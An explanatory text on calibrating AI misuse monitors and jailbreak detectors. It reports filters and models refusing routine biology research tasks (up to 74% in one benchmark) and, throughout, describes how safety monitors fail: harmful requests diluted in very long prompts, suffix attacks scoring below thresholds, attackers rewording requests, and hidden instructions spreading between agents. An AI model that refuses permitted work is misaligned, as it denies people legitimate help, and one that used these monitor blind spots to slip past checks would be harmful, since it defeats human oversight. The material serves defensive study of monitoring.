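Averaging scores over a short moving window and taking the highest average is a compromise between the maximum, which detects concentrated harm, and the mean, which detects harm spread thinly over many messages. The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ works similarly. Its developers trained it on averages over 16 tokens so that a single odd token would not stop a reply.

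Another method is to add up log-likelihood ratios. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that does this as observations arrive and stops when the sum crosses an upper or lower limit. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the upper limit is about ln(0.9 / 0.001) = 6.8. A message with a raw score of 2.7 adds 3.6 to the sum, so two in a row would trigger a flag, although neither would cross a raw-score threshold of 3.09 alone.

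Wald's test assumes that all observations come from the same source, but a conversation can start harmless and turn harmful later. An ordinary message subtracts 4.5 on average, so a long harmless opening would push the sum past the lower limit and end the monitoring before any harm appeared. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative prevents this, but the false-alarm rate then grows with the length of the conversation again.

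Giving the classifier more context can help more than any rule for combining scores. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) counts a conversation as flagged if any of its turns is flagged. The baseline classifier flagged every harmless conversation in the test set. The paper's own detector flagged 51% of them when it saw each user turn alone, and 22% when it also saw the user's earlier turns. The detector's miss rate also fell, from 6.3% to 4.2%. A 22% false-alarm rate is still far too high for a public service.

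Length can also distort a test, because if the harmful conversations are longer than the harmless ones, the maximum score will separate the two groups even if the classifier has learned nothing about harm. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tests a maximum over single turns and over windows of several turns, and samples conversations to match the lengths in a collection of attacks. An operator can also account for length by setting separate thresholds for short and long conversations, each based on the maximum scores of whole harmless conversations.

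### Google's probes and very long prompts

A prompt for a coding task may contain entire software projects, and a harmful request can be a tiny part of it. Suppose 100 tokens of such a request score 10 each, everything else scores −2, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean score is 4. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −1.999, so a classifier that uses the mean would miss the request.

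Kramár and colleagues measured this effect on Gemini by placing short requests among large amounts of code. They trained most of their probes and set the thresholds on short prompts only.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
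| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe uses a weighted mean instead of a plain one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. But even if each harmful token in the example above had 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 harmful tokens would make up only 1.6% of the total weight.

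MultiMax scores each token in several ways, takes the highest score from each way over the whole prompt instead of averaging, and adds these scores together. It missed almost none of the long attacks but raised many false alarms, which is common when taking a maximum over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A version with twice as many ways of scoring flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts, or about 10 of 812, so the difference from Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.7% could be due to chance. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked equally well, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts. The selected probe handled long prompts but still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation,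 compared with 14% for Flash.

To set each threshold, they minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The validation data contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in effect the threshold minimised

(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55

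At the minimum, the slope of the ROC curve is 10. That threshold is the best choice if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. An earlier version of the weighting gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which would make a miss as bad as 200 false alarms at the same base rate. Kramár and colleagues changed it after seeing how many attacks the probes missed.

They also built a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and leaves the rest to a language model. To find the best pair of thresholds, they started by sending every validation prompt to the language model. They then calculated how the error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring prompts or flagged the highest-scoring ones. At each step, they moved inwards whichever threshold added the least error per call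 saved, which gives the best trade-offs between accuracy and the number of language model calls. The error can fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The size of the improvement is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the published curve comes from trying different thresholds on the test data. Kramár and colleagues also give two figures for the share of prompts their most accurate cascade sends to Flash, 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is large at either figure, but the second stage would cost nearly three times as much at 8% as at 3%.

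## When ordinary traffic differs from the data the threshold was set on

A threshold set from a false-positive budget is a quantile of one particular sample. In the running example, 0.1% of the harmless exchanges in the operator's sample scored above 3.09. If harmless users later ask different questions, a different share of their exchanges will score above 3.09, even though the classifier and threshold haven't changed. Kramár and colleagues' very long prompts were an extreme case of this.

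Suppose the mean score of harmless exchanges rises from 0 to 0.5, perhaps because a popular programming tool has begun sending requests to the service. The FPR at a threshold of 3.09 rises from 0.1% to about 0.48%, and false alarms rise from 10,000 to about 48,000 a day. The same shift increases false alarms by a larger factor under a strict FPR budget than under a loose one, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster further from the centre.

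| Budget | Threshold | FPR after the shift | Multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 12.6% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 4.8 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.064% | 6.4 |

The operator can return to an FPR of 0.1% by raising the threshold to 3.59. If harmful exchanges score as before, this lowers the TPR from 46% to 28%, because the two curves are now closer together and changing the threshold can't separate them. An operator who instead weighs misses against false alarms, and considers one miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, should raise the threshold by less, from 2.27 to 2.67.

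A few users can have a similar effect. If the mean score rises by 2 for only 1% of harmless exchanges, the overall FPR goes from 0.1% to 0.24%, and more than half of all false alarms come from that 1%.

Shifts in the other direction are easy to miss because users don't complain about getting fewer false alarms. If the harmless mean falls to −0.5, the FPR drops to 0.017%. The operator could then lower the threshold to 2.59 and catch 66% of harm instead of 46% within the original budget.

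### Curated prompts and real users' prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how badly thresholds from tidy data fit real traffic. They tested five jailbreak detectors on four open language models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published attacks. Four of the detectors use the model's internal computations:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious.
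- A linear probe learns from the same 1,600 prompts.
- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the changes that training on it would make to the model's weights) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusal.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, is a simple baseline that flags prompts containing stretches of improbable text.

For each detector and model, the researchers chose the threshold that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a set of real users' messages to a chatbot. Finally, they set new thresholds on about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts and measured the average detection rate over the twelve attack families. The table shows the range across the four models.

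| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat with the 5% Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, 1% ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

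With Llama 2, MTK's false positive rate stayed close to the 5% budget on other Dolly prompts, so the threshold was right for the data it came from. Sampling error can't explain the failure on ToxicChat. When a threshold is set on 200 prompts with a 5% budget, chance could plausibly raise the false positive rate to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, the false positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

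The Dolly thresholds also exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 combinations on WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts. Some of those prompts might have been attacks that the automatic labels missed, but removing the ones with obvious jailbreak wording changed the results little.

Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, part of the reason may be that their harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts. An operator who sets a threshold on data from the same source as the training data is therefore likely to set it too low, even if the two sets share no prompts.

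The new thresholds brought MTK's FPR on ToxicChat back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly, although not exactly. But the linear probe's average detection rate fell from 95% to 71% on Llama 2, and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. A developer who published the detection rates from the Dolly thresholds alongside a "5% false-positive rate" would have reported a combination that the probe could not achieve on real traffic.

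The study's four language models are old and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attackers reused published prompts without trying to evade the detectors. Some attack families contained only a few dozen prompts. The detection rates also include attack prompts that didn't work. When the researchers read 40 replies that an automatic judge had called harmful, only 3 contained help that someone could act on. These limits don't weaken the finding about false alarms, which depends only on harmless prompts, but the detection rates may be a poor guide to current systems.

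### High AUROC with almost no detection

When the thresholds were set correctly for real users' prompts, whole families of attacks scored below them. The worst case was attacks that add a long, odd-looking suffix to a harmful request. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for these attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% threshold. If the scores had followed two bell curves of equal width, MTK would have caught about 63% with the same AUROC.

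Suppose every attack in a family gets the same score, and 6% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUROC is 0.94, because an attack outscores 94% of harmless prompts. With a false-positive budget of 5%, the detector catches none of the attacks because the threshold lies above their score, but with a budget of 7% it catches them all.

On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of the suffix attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at an FPR of 7.6%. An ordinary error in setting the threshold could therefore determine whether the detector caught all of these attacks or only about one in nine, even though its AUROC would be 0.942 in both cases.

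Of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. At a budget of 1%, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although average AUROCs reached 0.962. The perplexity baseline had an average AUROC below 0.6, but at the same budget it caught all the suffix attacks on three of the four models, because the suffixes are such improbable text. It was poor at detecting almost everything else, so it would be useful only alongside another detector.

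Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate for each attack family at a stated FPR on realistic traffic. The steep curves are another reason to report these rates at more than one FPR.

### How reference examples move the scores

A monitor's scores, like its threshold, can depend on a sample, which for MTK is a set of 1,600 reference prompts. With Mistral, detection of the suffix attacks could range from 0% to 100% on the same test prompts, depending on which reference prompts were drawn.

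To test whether the reference set's content was responsible, the researchers replaced 200 of the 800 malicious prompts with examples resembling the suffix attacks, then reset the threshold to 5%. Each figure in the table is an average over three reference sets.

| Model | Suffix attacks caught, before | After | Other families caught, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
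| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Replacing the same number of prompts with ordinary malicious ones had no such benefit, so the improvement came from the new examples. They closed the gap on three models, with modestly worse results on the other eleven families, but made all results worse on Mistral.

The effect is hard to predict partly because of MTK's design. It learns how harmless prompts relate to the reference set and flags any prompt that deviates from that pattern, in any direction. On three of the models, suffix attacks had fewer malicious neighbours than harmless prompts did. Adding references changes which prompts look unusual, so the developer can find out the effect only by measuring every attack family again.

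Published results can also depend on luck. Among about 50 random versions of MTK for each of four models, the version its developers released ranked first by average AUROC for three models and second for the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but someone who builds the same detector with a new reference set should expect somewhat worse results than the released version gives.

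### Other domains, later weeks and new templates

Different tasks can produce different scores even when all the users are harmless. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector measures how often the model accepts words proposed by a helper model, a rate that drops when a trigger is present. The normal rate is high for structured tasks such as coding but lower and more variable for summarising news, where many continuations are reasonable. The drop was detectable in all four domains tested, with an AUROC of 0.874 in the hardest, so the paper recommends keeping the detector and resetting its threshold on traffic from the intended use.

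Traffic also changes over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that thresholds set once on early weeks of real chat logs fired in 12% of later harmless weeks, against a target of 1%.

Even a change in request templates and email formats can raise a filter's false positive rate. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a public filter that tries to stop malicious instructions from spreading between AI agents. The filter scores each reply by how much wording it shares with the emails the agent has read. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and chose thresholds that raised no alerts on them. The filter then flagged 15 of 192 new replies from Luna and 69 of 192 from Sol, all written for different request templates and email formats.

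Zero false alarms in 192 would normally suggest a true rate below about 1.6%, but the new rates were 7.8% and 35.9%. In an earlier round, both sets of replies used the same templates, and the threshold raised no false alarms on the second set. Xiao changed the templates and the email formats together, so the test can't show which change caused the failure.

The higher threshold also made the filter nearly useless. Luna produced 19 replies that passed the hidden instruction on to later agents, and the filter caught 11 of them at its default threshold but only one at the new threshold. At the default, 164 of its 168 false alerts were on tasks in which the user had explicitly asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template. Resetting the threshold could not have solved this problem, because the score measures copying but not whether the user permitted it.

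### A low overall rate and a blocked profession

Life scientists often use words such as "pathogen" and "toxin", so a monitor with an acceptable average false-positive rate can still be nearly unusable for them. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers do. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% across 16 combinations of model and agent software.

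Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model could assess the task. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. The agents also received 46 tasks that concealed a real hazard, typically in an attached data file, and most combinations refused these less often than the routine ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to surface wording.

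The routine tasks are not a random sample of what biologists ask. Many contain alarming words, and the researchers say that even an ideal agent might refuse some of them, depending on how cautious its developer wants it to be. The 74% is therefore not an estimate of how often a biologist would be refused in a normal week.

If biologists send only one exchange in 1,000, a monitor could wrongly flag 40% of their exchanges and still keep its overall false positive rate (FPR) within the 0.1% budget. An operator can find the problem only by measuring the FPR separately for each profession or topic.

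### Thresholds for separate groups

Giving biologists their own, higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could also make the monitor miss most of their harmful exchanges. Suppose biologists' harmless exchanges have a mean score of 2 instead of 0, while their harmful exchanges still have a mean of 3. At the common threshold of 3.09, the monitor flags 14% of their harmless exchanges. A threshold of 5.09 would lower this to 0.1%, but the monitor would then catch only 1.8% of their harmful exchanges.

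Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harm is in the group. The table gives the likelihood-ratio rule's thresholds for biologists if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

| Harmful share of biologists' exchanges | Best threshold | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.19 | 12% | 42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.80 | 0.26% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.10 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

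If attackers are relatively common among people who ask about biology, the operator should keep flagging 12% of harmless exchanges, even though this is unfair to the people who sent them. If the operator admits only verified scientists and harm is much rarer among them, the best threshold is so high that the monitor flags almost nothing, and verification provides most of the protection. The rule therefore supports Wintermute and colleagues' view that an open consumer assistant and an access-controlled platform for verified scientists should have different standards.

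Giving every group the same FPR generally requires different thresholds from minimising total harm. An operator might still choose equal rates because it seems wrong for one profession to bear most of the false alarms. The classifier would then miss some additional harm, and the operator can calculate how much in advance with labelled examples from each group.

Each group also needs its own sample of harmless exchanges. Estimating an FPR of 0.1% to within half its value takes about 16,000 of them, which a small profession may not produce for months. The operator can pool similar groups or accept a looser budget until there is enough data. Group membership must also be hard to fake, or attackers will claim it.

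In the example, the problem is the classifier itself, because it separates harmful exchanges from ordinary ones much less well in biology than in other subjects. Wintermute and colleagues found some signs that an agent allowed to inspect the attached data can recognise hazards that a filter misses, but the filters blocked so many tasks that few cases were left to test this.

### Detecting a shift without labels

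Operators seldom learn which exchanges were harmful, so they need to detect shifts without labels. The simplest method is to count flags. In the running example, harmful exchanges account for 464 of the roughly 10,500 flags a day. If the total doubled, the likely cause would be a change in harmless traffic, because harmful exchanges would have to become more than twenty times as common to produce the same increase.

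Other methods compare all the scores, including those below the threshold. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that keeps the most recent 100 or 200 scores and compares them with a fixed reference sample. The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = the largest value of |F_new(s) − F_ref(s)| over all scores s

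F(s) is the share of scores at or below s. If 70% of the reference scores are at or below 0.2 but only 45% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25.

The monitor recalculates D after every prompt, and each recalculation could produce a high value by chance. To allow for this, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm at the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

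The main experiment used four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm came after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. Between 2% and 10% of the unchanged streams set off a false alarm, depending on the classifier.

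The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, so the failures are all false or early alarms. But the test was easy, because the traffic changed abruptly from all harmless to mostly harmful. In one of the five types of shift, the test program had cut the texts so short that 200 of the 300 contained only harmless filler, and the monitor still raised the alarm because the kind of text had changed.

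Each stream had only 500 prompts, so even a low false-alarm rate per stream would produce many false alarms at a large service. The invented service handles 10 million exchanges a day, enough for 20,000 streams of that length. If it monitored all of them, even a 2% rate would mean 400 false alarms a day. A large service would do better to compare samples of many thousands of scores at longer intervals.

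The alarm level has the same weakness as the thresholds it is supposed to protect, because it is set using a sample of harmless traffic. When Leong ran one classifier on a more varied mixture of harmless chat, code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. Creative writing was the main cause of the false alarms. Leong had removed the 62% of creative writing prompts that the classifier scored as unsafe, but the scores of the remaining ones still differed enough to set off alarms.

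A short window is also poor at detecting partial changes. In a simulation with 100-score windows, the new kind of text had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the KS monitor detected it in 80% of streams. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when the new text made up 4% of traffic, after about 930 prompts. Its reliability on mixed traffic is unclear, because one run of that experiment gave a false-alarm rate of about 7% and another gave nearly 100%.

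### A correction that fails without warning

After an alarm, an operator might want to adapt automatically to the new traffic. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, which gives each text a set of plausible labels instead of a single label. The set is meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, and the rate at which it does is called coverage. If the set contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains.

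Coverage falls when traffic changes, because the labelled examples used to build the sets no longer resemble it. The standard correction gives more weight to the old examples that look most like the new texts. To set the weights, Leong trained a small classifier to tell old texts from new ones using their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the safety classifier computes for each text. Old texts that the small classifier could easily mistake for new ones received high weights.

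The method failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings contain between 768 and 4,096 numbers per text, and there were only a few hundred texts, so the small classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It rated every old example as extremely unlike the new traffic, and every weight fell to the lowest value allowed. Because equal weights have the same effect as no weights, the corrected system was almost identical to the uncorrected one.

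The program reported no error. One common check, the effective sample size, reached its maximum of 300, which normally means that no small group of examples dominated the result. An operator can detect the failure by checking how many weights are at the lower limit.

Compressing each embedding to 32 numbers before calculating the weights raised coverage on real jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the method failed again for both. The gains may be worth less than they appear, because a system can reach high coverage by putting both labels in nearly every set, and Leong didn't measure how often the repaired systems abstained. The change in the data was also more drastic than the method is designed to correct, since all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful.

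A misuse monitor with a false-positive budget usually doesn't need this correction. Nearly all of its new traffic is harmless, so the operator can set the threshold again on a fresh sample.

### Changed scores and lost accuracy

An alarm from a monitor like Leong's means the scores have changed, but the change may have no effect on the monitor's decisions or may even improve them. Three shifts in the running example's harmless traffic show how weak the connection is between changed scores and worse decisions.

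| Change in harmless traffic | KS statistic | FPR at 3.09 |
|---|---|---|
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.48% |
| Half of the scores fall by 1 | 0.19 | 0.05% |
| 1% of the scores rise by 2 | 0.007 | 0.24% |

The KS statistic would be almost the same for the rise of 0.5 and the fall of 1, although the rise nearly quintuples the FPR and the fall halves it. Detecting the change in 1% of traffic, which more than doubles the FPR, would take samples of roughly 80,000 scores. The statistic measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is usually near the middle, while the FPR depends only on the upper tail. The daily flag count would show all three changes within a day. Neither method would detect a drop in the scores of harmful exchanges, because there are too few of them to affect either number.

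Shift detectors can also flag changes in real data that do little harm to a model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) examines models that make predictions from tables, such as bank and hospital records. On four datasets, accuracy fell by less than about 4.8 percentage points between the old and new data, too little to count as harmful in that study, but five standard shift detectors still separated the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9.

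*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's expected loss too far above its original level. For a misuse monitor, that loss could be the combined harm from misses and false alarms. This loss is hard to estimate without labels. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), Amoukou and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict the first model's errors and watched for a rise in predicted errors. Because the second model learns from past errors, it may be least reliable on new kinds of traffic.

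The right response to a shift also depends on its cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. Its method recreates the observed change on older labelled data to estimate how much performance has suffered and how much a repair would recover. In a misuse monitor, a software update that cuts off the start of each conversation could shift the scores just as an influx of new users would. Resetting the threshold would bring false alarms back within the limit either way, but after a faulty update it would also hide the fault, and the classifier would keep scoring truncated conversations.

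## Attackers who adapt and classifiers that are retrained

When harmless traffic changes, an operator can reset the threshold to bring false alarms back within the budget. Harmful users also change what they send, often because a monitor has blocked them, and resetting the threshold helps much less against those changes. Suppose attackers in the running example reword their requests so that the mean score of harmful exchanges falls from 3 to 2. A miss is still as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

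| Situation | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 349,000 |
| After it, old threshold | 2.27 | 1.2% | 39% | 722,000 |
| After it, new best threshold | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 717,000 |

The new threshold recovers 5 of the 38 percentage points and lowers the cost by less than 1%. A threshold only selects a point on the ROC curve, and the rewording has lowered the whole curve. To catch 77% of harm again, the operator would need a threshold of 1.27, which would flag about a million harmless exchanges a day. An operator with a false-positive budget of 0.1% would have no reason to move the threshold, because the scores of harmless exchanges haven't changed, but the TPR would fall from 46% to 14%.

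The loss is also hard to see because, at a threshold of 2.27, the monitor would raise only about 370 fewer flags a day out of 117,600, and the daily count varies by about that much through chance alone.

### Rules that people can respond to

A threshold based on past data is right only if future exchanges resemble past ones. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, explain why that condition fails when people know something about the rule. Their example is the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school. If a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could buy many books and leave them unread.

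They model the problem as a game in which the designer publishes a classifier and each person then decides whether to change their input. Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so a person who would otherwise be rejected makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2 units. The designer wants each verdict to be correct for the person's original input.

In a simple version of this game, attackers in the running example alter every harmful exchange that would have scored up to 1 above the threshold so that it scores 0.1 below it. They leave higher-scoring exchanges unchanged because altering them would take too much effort, and harmless users change nothing. With a threshold of 2.27, the monitor then catches only the 39% of harmful exchanges that score 3.27 or more.

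The operator then collects new data, finds 374 harmful exchanges a day clustered just below the threshold, and lowers it to 2.17 to catch them. The attackers adjust again. In the table, the operator always picks the threshold that would have been best on the latest data.

| Threshold | Daily cost the operator expects | Daily cost after attackers respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27 | 349,000 | 722,000 |
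| 2.17 | 353,000 | 718,000 |
| 2.07 | 368,000 | 720,000 |
| 1.97 | 396,000 | 732,000 |
| 1.87 | 437,000 | 756,000 |
| 2.87 | 469,000 | 828,000 |

The threshold jumps to 2.87 because the data collected at 1.87 contain no harmful exchanges scoring between 1.87 and 2.87, so raising it appears to miss no additional harmful exchanges. At 2.87, attackers no longer need to change their requests as much. The threshold chosen from the next data is then 2.27 again, and the cycle repeats.

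An operator who anticipated the attackers' response would choose a threshold of 2.15 and keep it, at a cost of 717,000 a day. The cycle costs 746,000 a day on average, so anticipating the response saves only about 4%. The effect on the operator's forecasts is much larger, since the real cost is about twice the expected one in most rounds. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) describes the better aim, which is for the designer to minimise the error that remains after people have adapted once.

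Lowering the threshold would work well if harmless users reworded their requests in the same way as attackers. A threshold of 1.27 would then flag exactly the exchanges that would have scored 2.27 or more before the rewording, and the TPR and FPR would return to 77% and 1.2%. School admissions are closer to this case, because good and bad applicants all want to get in. Most harmless users of an AI service never notice the monitor and have no reason to reword their requests.

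Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can efficiently compute a nearly optimal classifier if the cost of a change has the form

cost(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

Here x is the original input and y is the changed one. For example, the cost of going from 50 books to 100 is the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. For costs in general, they prove that even finding a classifier close to the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast.

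They also tested the approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a review. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when those estimates were considerably wrong and spammers changed their reviews only a little. Changing some features defeats the purpose of the message. For example, a spammer who removes a link to malware gains nothing by sending the rest. A misuse monitor that reads the model's replies has a similar advantage, since attackers can reword a request freely but still need the harmful content in the answer.

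Operators often try to avoid the problem by keeping the classifier secret. Hardt and colleagues point out that details may leak and that outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. A public AI service makes many decisions that outsiders can see.

### Rules that change how much misuse there is

A monitor can also affect whether people attempt misuse at all. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who change what they do in response to a classifier, and distinguishes this from the response studied in most work on strategic classification, where people change how they look to the classifier. For a misuse monitor, a change in what people do changes the base rate, while a change in how they look lowers the scores of harmful exchanges.

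Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, addresses the second kind. The designer first commits to a classifier. Each person then decides whether to comply with a rule, and only they know how burdensome complying would be for them. The classifier receives a noisy signal that tends to be higher for people who complied, and assigns each person a good or a bad outcome. Penn proves that the most accurate classifier always uses a single threshold but that, surprisingly, the threshold may be reversed, so that the good outcome goes to the people who look least likely to have complied.

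In her example, the signal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for people who complied and 0 for the rest. The good outcome is worth 5 units more than the bad one, and the burden of complying averages 0.75 units. The best ordinary threshold is about −0.1. It leads 81% of people to comply, and 78.7% of its verdicts are right. The best reversed threshold gives the good outcome only to people with signals below about −1.4. Compliance now reduces the chance of the good outcome, so only 13% comply, and about 80% of the verdicts are right. The reversed rule is more accurate because it makes people's behaviour more uniform and so easier to classify.

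Penn presents this as a warning about using accuracy as a goal. An operator who judged monitors only by their share of correct verdicts would have no reason to object to a rule that makes misuse easier to predict by encouraging it, though no sensible operator would adopt one. Counting the total harm that gets through avoids this problem, because more misuse then makes the result worse.

A classifier's effect on behaviour depends on how much more likely people are to be flagged if they misuse the service, which is TPR minus FPR. In the running example, this difference is greatest at a threshold of 1.5, where the two curves cross. It is 87 percentage points there, compared with 76 at 2.27 and 46 at 3.09. Suppose the threshold of 2.27 deters half the attackers. An operator who then applied the cost rule to the new, lower base rate would raise the threshold to 2.50, which would reduce the TPR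 to 69% and might bring some of those attackers back. The cost rule doesn't account for this because it treats the base rate as fixed.

### Training on what the monitor flagged

Only a better classifier can restore the separation that attackers have removed, and training one requires examples of the new requests. Reviewers who see only what the monitor flags will find few such examples. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses the term "selective labels" for cases like this, where past decisions hide the true outcome for some of the data.

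Lenders have long had this problem, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* describes ["reject inference"], in which lenders estimate those missing outcomes and add them to the data.

The 2021 paper treats selective labels as a form of missing data. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a similar problem in fraud detection, where a bank that blocks the opening of an account never finds out whether it would have been fraudulent. The operator of a misuse monitor is better placed, because the text of an exchange is usually enough to judge it, whether or not the monitor flagged it, though a reviewer still has to read it.

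At a threshold of 3.09, reviewers in the running example find 464 harmful exchanges a day among the flags. If the developer then treats everything else as harmless, the other 536 enter the training data with the wrong label, and the next classifier learns to give similar requests low scores. The harmful exchanges that reviewers find are also unrepresentative, with a mean score of 3.86 compared with 3 for all harmful exchanges. After attackers have lowered the overall mean to 2, reviewers find only 138 harmful exchanges a day, with a mean of 3.60. These are mostly the requests that changed least, so a new classifier trained on them learns little about the attacks that get through.

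Reweighting the labelled examples can't fix this. It gives more weight to examples that were unlikely to receive a label, but an exchange below the threshold had no chance of receiving one. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that standard corrections often fail for selective labels.

### What random audits cost

An operator can fill the gap by having people read a random sample of the exchanges that the monitor didn't flag, but this takes a lot of labor when harm is rare. In the running example, one unflagged exchange in about 18,600 is harmful. A reviewer who needs five minutes for each exchange would take 194 working days, on average, to find one harmful exchange. To estimate the number of misses to within half its value, reviewers would have to find about 16 of them. That means reading about 298,000 exchanges, which would take 50 reviewers about three months.

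A small audit that finds no misuse is weak evidence that the classifier misses little. If all 3,000 exchanges in an audit were harmless, the 3/n bound used for false alarms means there could still be nearly 10,000 misses a day and a TPR of only 4%.

Dividing the exchanges into bands by score makes the work more productive:

| Raw score | Exchanges per day | Harmful per day | Exchanges read per harmful one found |
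|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3.09 | 218,000 | 377 | 578 |
| Below 2 | 9,772,000 | 159 | 61,000 |

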